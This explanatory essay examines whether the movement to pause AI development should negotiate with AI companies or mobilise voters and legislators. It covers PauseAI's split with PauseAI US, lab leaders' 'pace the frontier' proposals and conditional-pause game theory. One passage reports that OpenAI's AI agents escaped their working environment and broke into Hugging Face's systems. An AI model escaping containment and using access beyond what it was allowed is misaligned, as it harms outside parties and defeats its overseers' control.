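# Should a popular movement against AI development negotiate with AI companies or mobilise the public to decide?

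## The disagreement, and the groups and companies involved

Since 2023 a small protest movement has campaigned to halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence, arguing that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. Its groups broadly agree on the danger and, with some variation, on the remedy, but they disagree about how to deal with the companies that build AI. Some activists want to bring the companies, or at least the people who work at them, into talks with citizens and governments. Others think the public and its lawmakers should decide, with people at AI companies having the same say as anyone else.

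The disagreement became public around the start of September 2026, when PauseAI, an international network of volunteers, withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US, a separate organisation. PauseAI said it would keep criticising harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, arguing that the movement would not win by vilifying "the people we're trying to bring to the table". On LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, one commenter did not understand why a popular movement would want the labs at the table at all, when the people in them ought to get roughly one vote each.

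The two organisations had already distanced themselves from each other. In mid-2026 da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI US was a distinct body with its own leaders and approach. The two groups differ largely over how to treat people who work at AI companies. PauseAI's code of conduct tells members to "critique ideas, not people". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies Holly Elmore as founder and executive director of PauseAI US. She has argued publicly that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that there is no right way to deliver that message. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which followed attacks on the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and his home, says the group rejects such attacks because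 it thinks them unethical, whatever they might do for its goals.

### Labs, superintelligence, pauses and treaties

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is run by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Marchers have also stopped outside Meta and xAI. These companies have investors to satisfy. OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public but postponed the sale in September 2026, as Barmann reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* (2026).

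Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. *Superintelligent AI*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, instead defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and says it could arrive before 2030. Both definitions describe a finished system, but a ban has to take effect before anyone finishes one, so a regulator can't use either to decide when to step in. This is one reason to aim a pause at training, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. Da Rui and Fournes ultimately want a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, with ways to check compliance and a permanent body to enforce it.

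A pause is a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI until certain conditions hold. Existing models would keep running. PauseAI doesn't object to its members using AI, and has used it to translate its website. Groups differ on what should end a pause. PauseAI wants a halt "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", so a lab could meet the technical condition and still not meet the political one. Humans in Control, an American group, asks for strong scientific evidence that people can control a superintelligent system before anyone develops it.

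The two main routes to a pause give companies very different roles. Under a conditional pause, one company or country promises to stop if its competitors stop too. Among companies, this cannot begin until chief executives make such promises. Under a treaty-based pause, states agree to stop and then impose the halt on companies by law. Because a treaty is a binding agreement between states, companies cannot be parties to it, and governments could in principle write one without any executives taking part.

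### What a seat at the table can mean

People in this dispute use "the table" for at least three different things.

Negotiating can mean bargaining, where the movement and a company each give something up. For example, the company might promise to slow down, and the movement might call off a campaign or publicly credit the company for it. A movement that bargains treats the company's consent as worth making concessions for.

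Negotiation can also mean joining talks that governments lead. Ministers convene the talks and make the decisions, and companies attend because they know how the models work and would have to carry out whatever the governments agree. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was roughly of this kind. Company executives attended, and PauseAI protested outside.

Campaigners can also talk to staff. An engineer or safety researcher cannot commit an employer to anything, but can resign, speak publicly, advise campaigners or put pressure on managers from within. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. There were more than three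 times as many signatories as people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026. Amodei was among them, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, so talking to staff is not always clearly separate from talking to the company. Humans in Control does separate staff from company leaders when it raises money. It accepts donations from employees of frontier labs but refuses them from founders and top executives.

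PauseAI uses the phrase "to the table" loosely, for what sounds more like a summit than a negotiation. In its essay on respectful dialogue, it describes its work as bringing "all stakeholders to the table", meaning citizens, civil society, politicians and industry, through democratic means that include protest. Later in the essay, it says "decision makers" should come together and settle on a solution, and describes its own role as bringing them together and preparing the ground.

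Da Rui and Fournes sort company leaders by motive. Some leaders think the race is inevitable and stay in it because they fear things would go worse without them. PauseAI wants to show these leaders a way out through cooperation, and to have them ready to commit to a pause when their peers do. Other leaders are reckless, and da Rui and Fournes say a treaty must bind them and don't propose talking to them.

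In September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic drew a burst of public attention, PauseAI directed its requests to governments. Fournes urged supporters to drop everything and contact politicians and journalists. He suggested that Americans ask Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and that Britons ask their prime minister, Andy Burnham, to convene a treaty summit. He said other governments should act within their own borders and press Washington. He listed no requests to companies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which has "Pause AI" and ControlAI among its signatories, includes the principle that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

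All this fits government-led talks combined with dialogue with staff. PauseAI does not offer the companies a trade in any of these texts. One commenter on the September announcement took a similar view, guessing with low confidence that Fournes did not mean formal negotiations or talks with chief executives such as Altman. The announcement gives that guess some support, because PauseAI said in it that it expected the AI safety community to support a pause if the movement showed that this was the better path. Many AI safety researchers work at the labs, and PauseAI may have had them in mind.

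One passage is harder to interpret. Leaders who sign up "when their peers do" are agreeing to something very like a conditional pause, which among companies would require chief executives to take part. But Da Rui and Fournes have politicians in mind there as well as executives, so the passage may describe states joining a treaty one after another. They don't say which they mean. A movement that lists industry among the stakeholders without explaining industry's role can expect suspicious questions.

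### The groups

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, which a handful of people attended. In 2025 PauseAI reported over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. By mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes counted more than fifteen national groups and around 200 volunteer applications a month, and said PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since its founding. The London march drew 300 people, and they call it the largest AI safety protest to that date. They expected the money to run out in October 2026, though Fournes later mentioned a donation that would cover about two more months.

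PauseAI wants a binding international treaty, and it calls the pause a tool it would give up for a better one. Its French chapter planned a march in Paris for 14 November, with a route that reflected the demand for a treaty by going from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*).

PauseAI US also asks for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, so the September split was not about the demand. But the group has its own view of how asking for a treaty helps. It expects most of its impact to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, which would make milder safety measures possible even without a treaty. On this view, the movement can succeed without the agreement of any AI company.

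Of the groups here, Stop the AI Race is the one that puts its central demand to the companies. Nearly 200 people joined the group, organised by Michael Trazzi, in a march past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 22 March 2026, according to Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition*. It wants the chief executive of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who marched with the group, was drawn to the protest because somebody could conceivably meet its objective. Turnout has been uneven, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters on 17 September, when AI risk was getting heavy news coverage.

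Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has a longer-term plan. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, has been its executive director since 10 August. Paid staff train volunteers, who recruit and lead their own teams, with a focus on states that vote early in the presidential primaries. The group aims to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election and eventually to win a verifiable international agreement that bars any company or country from developing superintelligence without strong evidence that people can control it. It does not expect voluntary company safeguards to be enough for the worst risks. The group has volunteer teams and has given presentations in several states, but says it is too early to tell whether the volunteers will stay.

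Irreplaceable is the newest and broadest of the groups. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade union leaders launched it in August 2026, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). It demands "a say" (public control over where AI gets used), "a stake" (a share in the economic gains) and "a slowdown" (a stop to systems that threaten human existence). Its concerns include extinction as well as jobs, children's safety and electricity bills. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a timetable from recruiting in 2026 to binding federal rules by 1 January 2030, and companies appear in it only as opponents. On 20 October 2026 the group led a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people standing outside OpenAI's office.

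Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". Stop the AI Race partnered in the walkout, although its own demand depends on those CEOs making a promise. So activists are less clearly divided into two camps than the arguments are.

ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence and puts most of its effort into persuading legislators. Since November 2024 it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers back its campaign. It also helps tens of thousands of people write to their representatives, so it is not purely an insider group. Fournes puts its budget at about ten times PauseAI's and considers the two groups complementary, because ControlAI makes the case to politicians while PauseAI brings in voters who care how those politicians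 respond.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No pause is in force. Leaders of the frontier labs have called for slower development, and the United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI, but the labs are still training and releasing more capable models.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI until sufficient safety mechanisms exist. Through its *Congress* petition, the environmental group Food & Water Watch is still asking members to sponsor the bill. Sanders wants the subject raised in election campaigns and told Wu that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament, from both houses, asked Burnham in September to support a ban that the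 MP Alex Sobel had proposed. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

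## The case for bringing the companies to the table

The argument for talks assumes that many of the people who build AI would rather slow down but can't see how. In its essay on respectful dialogue, PauseAI wrote that many in the industry "believe they are trapped in an AI race they cannot stop". It based this on whistleblowers' public accounts and on the experience of its own chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers, who spent years in the industry before quitting in alarm. Someone who keeps building only because a rival would otherwise get there first wants much the same thing as PauseAI, but lacks a way to stop together with that rival. Talks might provide one.

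PauseAI also had in mind members of the public who fear inaction so much that they have "lost faith in the democratic process". Protest and dialogue give them something lawful to do. PauseAI thinks talks can succeed, too, and cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told the group he was hopeful that the crucial decision makers would agree on a mechanism to bring AI under control.

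But PauseAI's essay gives evidence only that people feel trapped in a race, not that they would want to stop if everyone else did. The July 2026 staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, comes closer to showing that. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reasons for signing in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and they vary a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that nobody will stop alone, so survival depends on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed while writing "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether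 a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one.

So the letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they would accept a halt. The signatories are also a minority. One tally quoted by Mowshowitz, based on LinkedIn headcounts, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though senior people signed at a much higher rate. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that a bridge would close at once if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

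### What the lab leaders offered in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this accident, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), because they thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. The idea that companies should coordinate therefore has support from elected legislators as well as activists.

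Two days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He believed no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). His one commitment on OpenAI's behalf was that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in his own *An Alien Mind*. This promise is bolder than a conditional pause because it doesn't depend on what competitors do, but it is also vaguer because OpenAI alone would judge what is needed.

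Anthropic's chief executive went into more detail on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, each with its own conditions:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever other companies did.
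2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can fall foul of antitrust law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with attention to how hard compliance is to verify.

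The slowdown comes in the second and third steps, which both depend on other people. Anthropic's only unconditional promise was to let outsiders watch it. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted perhaps an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

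Altman replied the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and promised more details soon (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He did not specify a rate of progress or any circumstances in which OpenAI would stop. He also told employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data centre capacity (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

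In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable, and eight months later he was asking for one. People who favour dialogue can take some encouragement from this evidence that executives change their minds. But he attributed his change to the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors and to the Hugging Face incident, and did not cite conversation with campaigners as a reason.

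His motives drew suspicion too. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A campaigner who wants talks can grant most of this. A company with a selfish interest in slowing down still has an interest in slowing down, and negotiators have always worked with interests. (Whether it would keep its word is another matter.)

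The distance between the two sides is a bigger difficulty for talks. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he announced that Anthropic would slow down a little. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while PauseAI wants a halt with no set end date, lasting until people know how to proceed safely.

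### A promise to stop if the others stop

Stop the AI Race tries to close this distance with a conditional pause, in which each chief executive promises to stop if every other major lab does too. The first to promise could do so tomorrow, because the company would not have to stop work or fall behind its competitors. Campaigners can then ask the next company's chief executive to match the promise. Each new promise makes refusal more awkward, because it is harder for an executive to say "we can't stop while they're racing" when competitors have offered to stop. Once every major lab has promised, the condition is met and all of them must halt together.

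Each promise takes effect only if every other major lab "credibly" pauses too, so one major lab that stays out can release the rest. Somebody also has to decide which labs count as major, and somebody has to check that each has stopped.

Whether the plan could work even on paper depends on what executives want. Journalists often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game each lab ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

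- it races while the others halt
- everyone halts
- everyone races
- it halts while the others race

With those preferences, a promise achieves little by itself, because each lab does better by carrying on in secret once the others stop. The agreement therefore needs inspection and penalties. If executives instead most want everyone to halt, because they think even the winner would lose control of what it had built, the labs are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each lab then needs only confidence that the others will stop, and public promises can supply some of that. PauseAI describes this kind of game when it portrays people as trapped in a race they dislike.

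Besides thinking a pause infeasible, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting one: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. A halt that verifiably included China would address only the first, and someone who holds the other two might well turn down a halt that everybody else had accepted. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. So campaigners who want him to make the conditional promise have to change his estimate of the danger, not just reassure him about his competitors.

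Some activists have gone on hunger strike to press demands like this on executives. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a fast outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing. Michael Trazzi, who later organised Stop the AI Race, and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did. The strikers ended their fasts without a commitment from either company.

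Of the chief executives, Hassabis has come closest to agreeing to a conditional pause. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause, and he said he thought so. His remark doesn't bind Google, and its condition includes countries, while Stop the AI Race asks only about labs. After the San Francisco march in March, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI came closest to answering in what their leaders wrote in September. Amodei offered evaluators and coordinated limits, Altman offered evaluators, and Musk agreed with Amodei, but none of the three promised to stop if the others did.

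Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the March crowd as mostly male, very earnest and small enough to fit in a couple of commuter train cars, and suggests that a demand as hedged as this one can rally only a limited number of people. That seems right, because campaigners chose a conditional statement that a chief executive might be willing to make, and such a statement is hard to turn into a chant that draws a large crowd.

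### Allies inside the companies

The case for talking to staff is stronger, because it doesn't require any company to agree to anything. Employees see how models behave in training and whether a lab follows its own rules. People also listen when employees speak up, and one resignation has arguably had more effect than any march. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Berkowitz credits his resignation with driving the week in which the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness", amid a surge of anger in Congress.

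Safety researchers at the companies can also help the movement without striking a deal with campaigners or even meeting them. One commenter on the split between PauseAI and PauseAI US gave the example of a researcher who publishes a paper on some dangerous AI behaviour, which campaigners then show to politicians as a reason to stop. But a researcher who expects the movement to treat them as a criminal has less reason to write the paper, or to leave the company and join the movement.

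Some lab employees agree with the campaigners who distrust the labs. Explaining why he signed the July letter, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual labs, should settle the pace of AI. He added that the public can't decide anything without information on what the labs are training and using internally. Lab staff are the obvious people to provide that information.

The objection is that concerned insiders have been at the labs all along, and the labs raced anyway. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared the situation to finding that people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. His remark, quoted in Transformer, was aimed at the whole AI safety community. Staff also don't always speak for themselves. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the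 July letter, so campaigners should be careful about treating it as a staff revolt. Resigning is stronger evidence of conviction than signing a text that management likes.

Those who want company staff as allies often point to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. The Franck Report, written by a group of them in Chicago in June 1945, warned that using the bomb without notice would start an arms race, and urged the government to demonstrate it first on uninhabited ground. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki anyway. The physicists had more success later. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together, and in 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Five years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, where they still couldn't agree on how to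 check for them.

The physicists' role in nuclear arms control is a decent precedent for working with engineers, above all on verification, where governments needed people who knew what a violation would look like. It lends little support to bargaining with companies, because the physicists advised governments, and the governments negotiated. Most of the physicists also had no financial stake in building more bombs, whereas an AI engineer's pay often includes shares in the employer. In 1945, when the physicists had expertise but no political force behind them, officials overruled them.

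### Actions, character and prosecution

If staff are potential allies, how campaigners talk about them matters. PauseAI bases its rule against attacking people's character on its commitment to nonviolence, and it wants to make it easy for people who disagree to change their minds. The attack on Altman's home also gave it a practical reason to be careful. Transformer reported that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server.

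Several critics on LessWrong thought the rule was badly wrong to treat an attack on someone's character as a form of violence. They argued that people judge character all the time to decide whom to trust, and that a community that gives this up can't defend itself against dishonest leaders. This objection applies most strongly to a movement that wants to negotiate, because anyone about to accept a chief executive's promise needs to ask whether that person has kept earlier ones.

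Another commenter suggested a compromise. Organisations would stick to facts that anyone can check, for example that OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, used it, and ended up with the same chief executive. Individual members could draw their own conclusions about motives. An organisation can't see into anyone's mind, and once it judges somebody's character, thousands of members may repeat the judgement without having thought about it. The compromise would keep nearly all of PauseAI's rule in practice and drop the weak argument about violence.

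One commenter summarised Elmore's case for confrontation: the situation is an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, an angry exchange may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public callouts bring in donations and recruits. One of her defenders added that a lasting ban would probably require AI research to become taboo, which won't happen while the public admires the researchers as an elite. The commenter doubted that harsh moral condemnation had worked well for animal advocates, but both sides relied mostly on personal impressions.

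The argument was most heated over prosecution. A commenter said Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg trial" of everyone who works at an AI company, including safety researchers, and thought this went beyond criticism to an indirect call for state violence. Defenders replied that a criminal trial is the opposite of mob violence, that states exist partly to punish people who endanger everyone else, and that the courts may be among the movement's best tools. Opponents answered that Nuremberg brings to mind victors executing the losers under laws written after the fact. Defenders said the tribunal had brought an unusual amount of justice to a situation with no legal framework and had executed very few people.

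Much of this dispute was over a word, but it also raises a question about incentives. An engineer who expects to be put on trial if the movement wins has a strong reason to help defeat it. The threat applies to safety researchers who were considering helping the movement as well as to executives who never would. A law that made frontier training a crime from a stated future date would avoid this problem, because employees could leave before it took effect and the state could still prosecute anyone who continued.

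None of this settles whether the movement should bargain with the companies. One of PauseAI's defenders pointed out that a movement can refuse to threaten an engineer with a Nuremberg-style trial and still not want to negotiate with Sam Altman.

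## The case for mobilising the public to decide

The LessWrong commenter who was puzzled by PauseAI's talk of a table would give lab staff about the same say over the future as everybody else, which means one vote each. By that rule, Sam Altman is owed a seat only as much as any other person is. The commenter thought PauseAI plainly meant something else, and worried that it would adopt a stance that makes little sense for a popular movement. The commenter also expected that an international treaty pausing AI would leave little to settle with the labs.

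These were a few sentences in a comment thread, and the commenter didn't develop them into a theory. Spelled out, the argument behind them is roughly this:

1. If frontier AI goes badly wrong, the harm falls on everyone, including people who never built or bought any of it.
2. Nobody has given the companies a mandate to impose that risk.
3. A treaty that states write into law binds the companies whether or not they agree to it.
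4. So a movement that bargains with the companies gives them a standing they lack, in exchange for a consent it doesn't need.

The argument assumes that people who bear a risk should have an equal say over it, which democratic theorists dispute. It also treats negotiating with someone as recognising their authority, but police negotiate with kidnappers without conceding that kidnappers have any right to their hostages. The conclusion follows only if talks change how onlookers see the companies. In politics they sometimes do, because a company that has negotiated with its fiercest critics can tell legislators that the matter is being dealt with.

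People who disagree with the commenter reject different parts of the argument. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible denies that there is any serious risk to distribute. A defender of the companies can say that firms don't need a mandate, because they may develop whatever the law allows, and legislators could have banned frontier training but haven't. But anyone who says this concedes that the decision belongs to legislators, and the mobilisers want to take it to them.

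Amodei accepts that the risks are grave and wants governments involved, but doubts that anyone could enforce a treaty to halt AI development in authoritarian countries. Donald Trump opposes having a treaty at all. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Stop the AI Race could accept every premise and still point out that a chief executive could make a promise this week, while a treaty binds nobody until it exists.

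PauseAI could also accept every premise if it uses "the table" to mean government-led talks in which industry has no veto. It would then disagree with the commenter mostly about wording.

### Elmore's case against friendly access

Holly Elmore also thinks the movement shouldn't court the labs, but she starts from the judgement that their work is morally wrong. She thinks people should say so to those who do it, including their friends. The principle of one person, one vote involves no such judgement. Under it, an engineer at Anthropic has the same vote as everyone else and is someone to outvote or persuade.

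Elmore's reaction to Joe Carlsmith shows how far she takes this. Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk who had worked at a large grant-making organisation, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore publicly commented, "Sellout". One of her defenders argued that someone who helps to advance AI despite a high risk that it kills everyone is acting badly and deserves judgement for it. A critic replied that it matters whether the person knows they are acting badly. That defence is weaker for Carlsmith than for most, since he had written about the danger himself. He could still say that a dangerous company is better with careful people in it, and Elmore's argument depends on that being false or at least self-serving.

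Elmore argues that access to AI companies corrupts judgement. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she complains of a "mutual pact" among people in AI safety to think well of themselves for their "corrupt relationships with the industry". She has argued elsewhere that effective altruists, members of a movement that has funded much of AI safety research, mostly dismiss a pause because supporting one would damage their reputation with the labs and their access to the labs. A critic who hopes for a job, an early look at a model or an invitation to a conference has reasons to soften the criticism before anyone asks. A former OpenAI employee replied to Elmore that they had struggled with the same thing there. The employee wrote that the companies had made it cool to race and uncool to mention that racing might kill everyone, and that money and status affect even people who think they are immune.

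In an exchange reproduced in *AI 161 Part 2*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked what people had expected the capture of an opposition to look like, if not labs doing some real good in exchange for immunity from critics. The journalist Kelsey Piper disliked the implication that doing good is worse than doing something useless because it makes a company harder to criticise. Both can be right, since a lab's money can help cure a disease and also buy silence. Observers should therefore watch whether recipients keep criticising the lab.

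The evidence for this is personal testimony. The claim is also hard to test, because someone who believes it can treat any friendly remark about a lab as evidence for it. A fair test would compare what the same people said before and after they gained access, but nobody in this dispute offers one.

Condemning individuals also has drawbacks. A reply to *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* warned that doing so closes off communication and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually and for groups to negotiate. The writer was happy for campaigners to tell an engineer that the work is evil, and that the company's goal is among the evilest possible, so long as they didn't call the engineer evil. Few engineers will feel the difference in the moment, but the distinction leaves them the option of quitting and being welcome afterwards.

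### From a crowd to a treaty

Some activists have given up on winning AI companies' consent to regulation because the companies fought even a modest safety bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. Several large AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One advocate of a mass movement concluded that the companies had never been negotiating at all and would not approve any safety law worth having. That conclusion is a little overstated, because Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. But Anthropic's lukewarm approval didn't save the bill, and asking for less did not reduce the other companies' opposition.

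The alternative is to make politicians want a pause whatever the companies think. One commenter worked backwards from a treaty to the steps needed to reach it, and the companies appear in those steps only as an obstacle. States have to negotiate the treaty, with provisions for monitoring and enforcement. Each government has to want it, and be able to act on that because its constituents want it too. The constituents have to understand AI well enough to care, and believe that speaking up makes a difference. For them to be right about that, industry lobbying must not override them and quarrels among themselves must not distract them.

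Getting from public pressure to a treaty takes many steps, and the approach fits some countries better than others. American or British voters can remove a government that ignores them, but Chinese citizens can't vote Xi Jinping out, and no treaty would do much without China. Mobilisation in democracies can at best produce leaders willing to make China an offer. Bernie Sanders thinks that would be enough, and cites Ronald Reagan, a staunch anti-communist who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

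Campaigners also disagree about how much to ask of each supporter. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks for very little. Online video creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers invite viewers to sign a short statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The form asks for a postal code so that the signature can reach the signer's own representative, who takes a greater risk by ignoring a few thousand constituents than by ignoring a million people from elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn.

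Humans in Control asks for much more. It wants volunteers who will give time regularly and lead a team. It hopes to make the winner of the 2028 presidential election more likely to take meaningful executive action on AI early in 2029. It chose the presidency because the executive branch has wide authority over federal agencies and international negotiations, and the primaries because candidates are still working out their positions then and volunteers can ask them at campaign events what they would do. American law limits what charities can do in elections, so the group has a charitable arm for education and training and a separate arm for work involving candidates. For now it is mostly building its base of supporters. It planned a day of local presentations on AI risks across the country for 14 November 2026.

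Humans in Control acknowledges that organising alone won't produce an international agreement, which would also take technical work on verification, competent officials and diplomacy. It argues that political will is most lacking. The plan's weakness is its timing. ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and if that is right, a president who starts work in early 2029 will have very little time to negotiate an agreement. Humans in Control also supports efforts under the present administration, but its own programme is designed for the next one.

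In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore says the movement must not wait for the "warning shot" that some people expect, a disaster large enough to frighten everyone into action but small enough to survive. Elmore calls it ghastly to hope that people die so that raising the alarm gets easier.

### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable tried to show public anger directly with rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. KQED reported that protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office held signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Those holding this sign shared the LessWrong commenter's complaint that the companies are using a power nobody voted to give them. The protesters wanted development to stop so that the public and Congress could set rules for the technology.

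The organisers still relied heavily on insiders. Irreplaceable filled its call to walk out with warnings from people in the industry, including Amodei, Altman and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. It cited their warnings as evidence against their own companies and asked them for nothing. This approach works only while some insiders are willing to speak candidly in public.

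Irreplaceable's model is the rally of 12 June 1982, when around a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. It says that experts had called the idea naive, and that Washington and Moscow then backed away from nuclear war. The two governments did not sign the treaty that scrapped their medium-range nuclear missiles until five years later, and historians still argue about how much the marchers had to do with it.

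### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the nearest thing the mobilisers have to a law they could ask a candidate to support. Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, which made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on 23 September. Its main terms are:

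- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules and a review process in place
- after that, a duty on companies to submit their plans before development and to get federal approval before public release
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
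- a national policy of seeking international agreements, backed by measures such as export controls, to stop superintelligence everywhere

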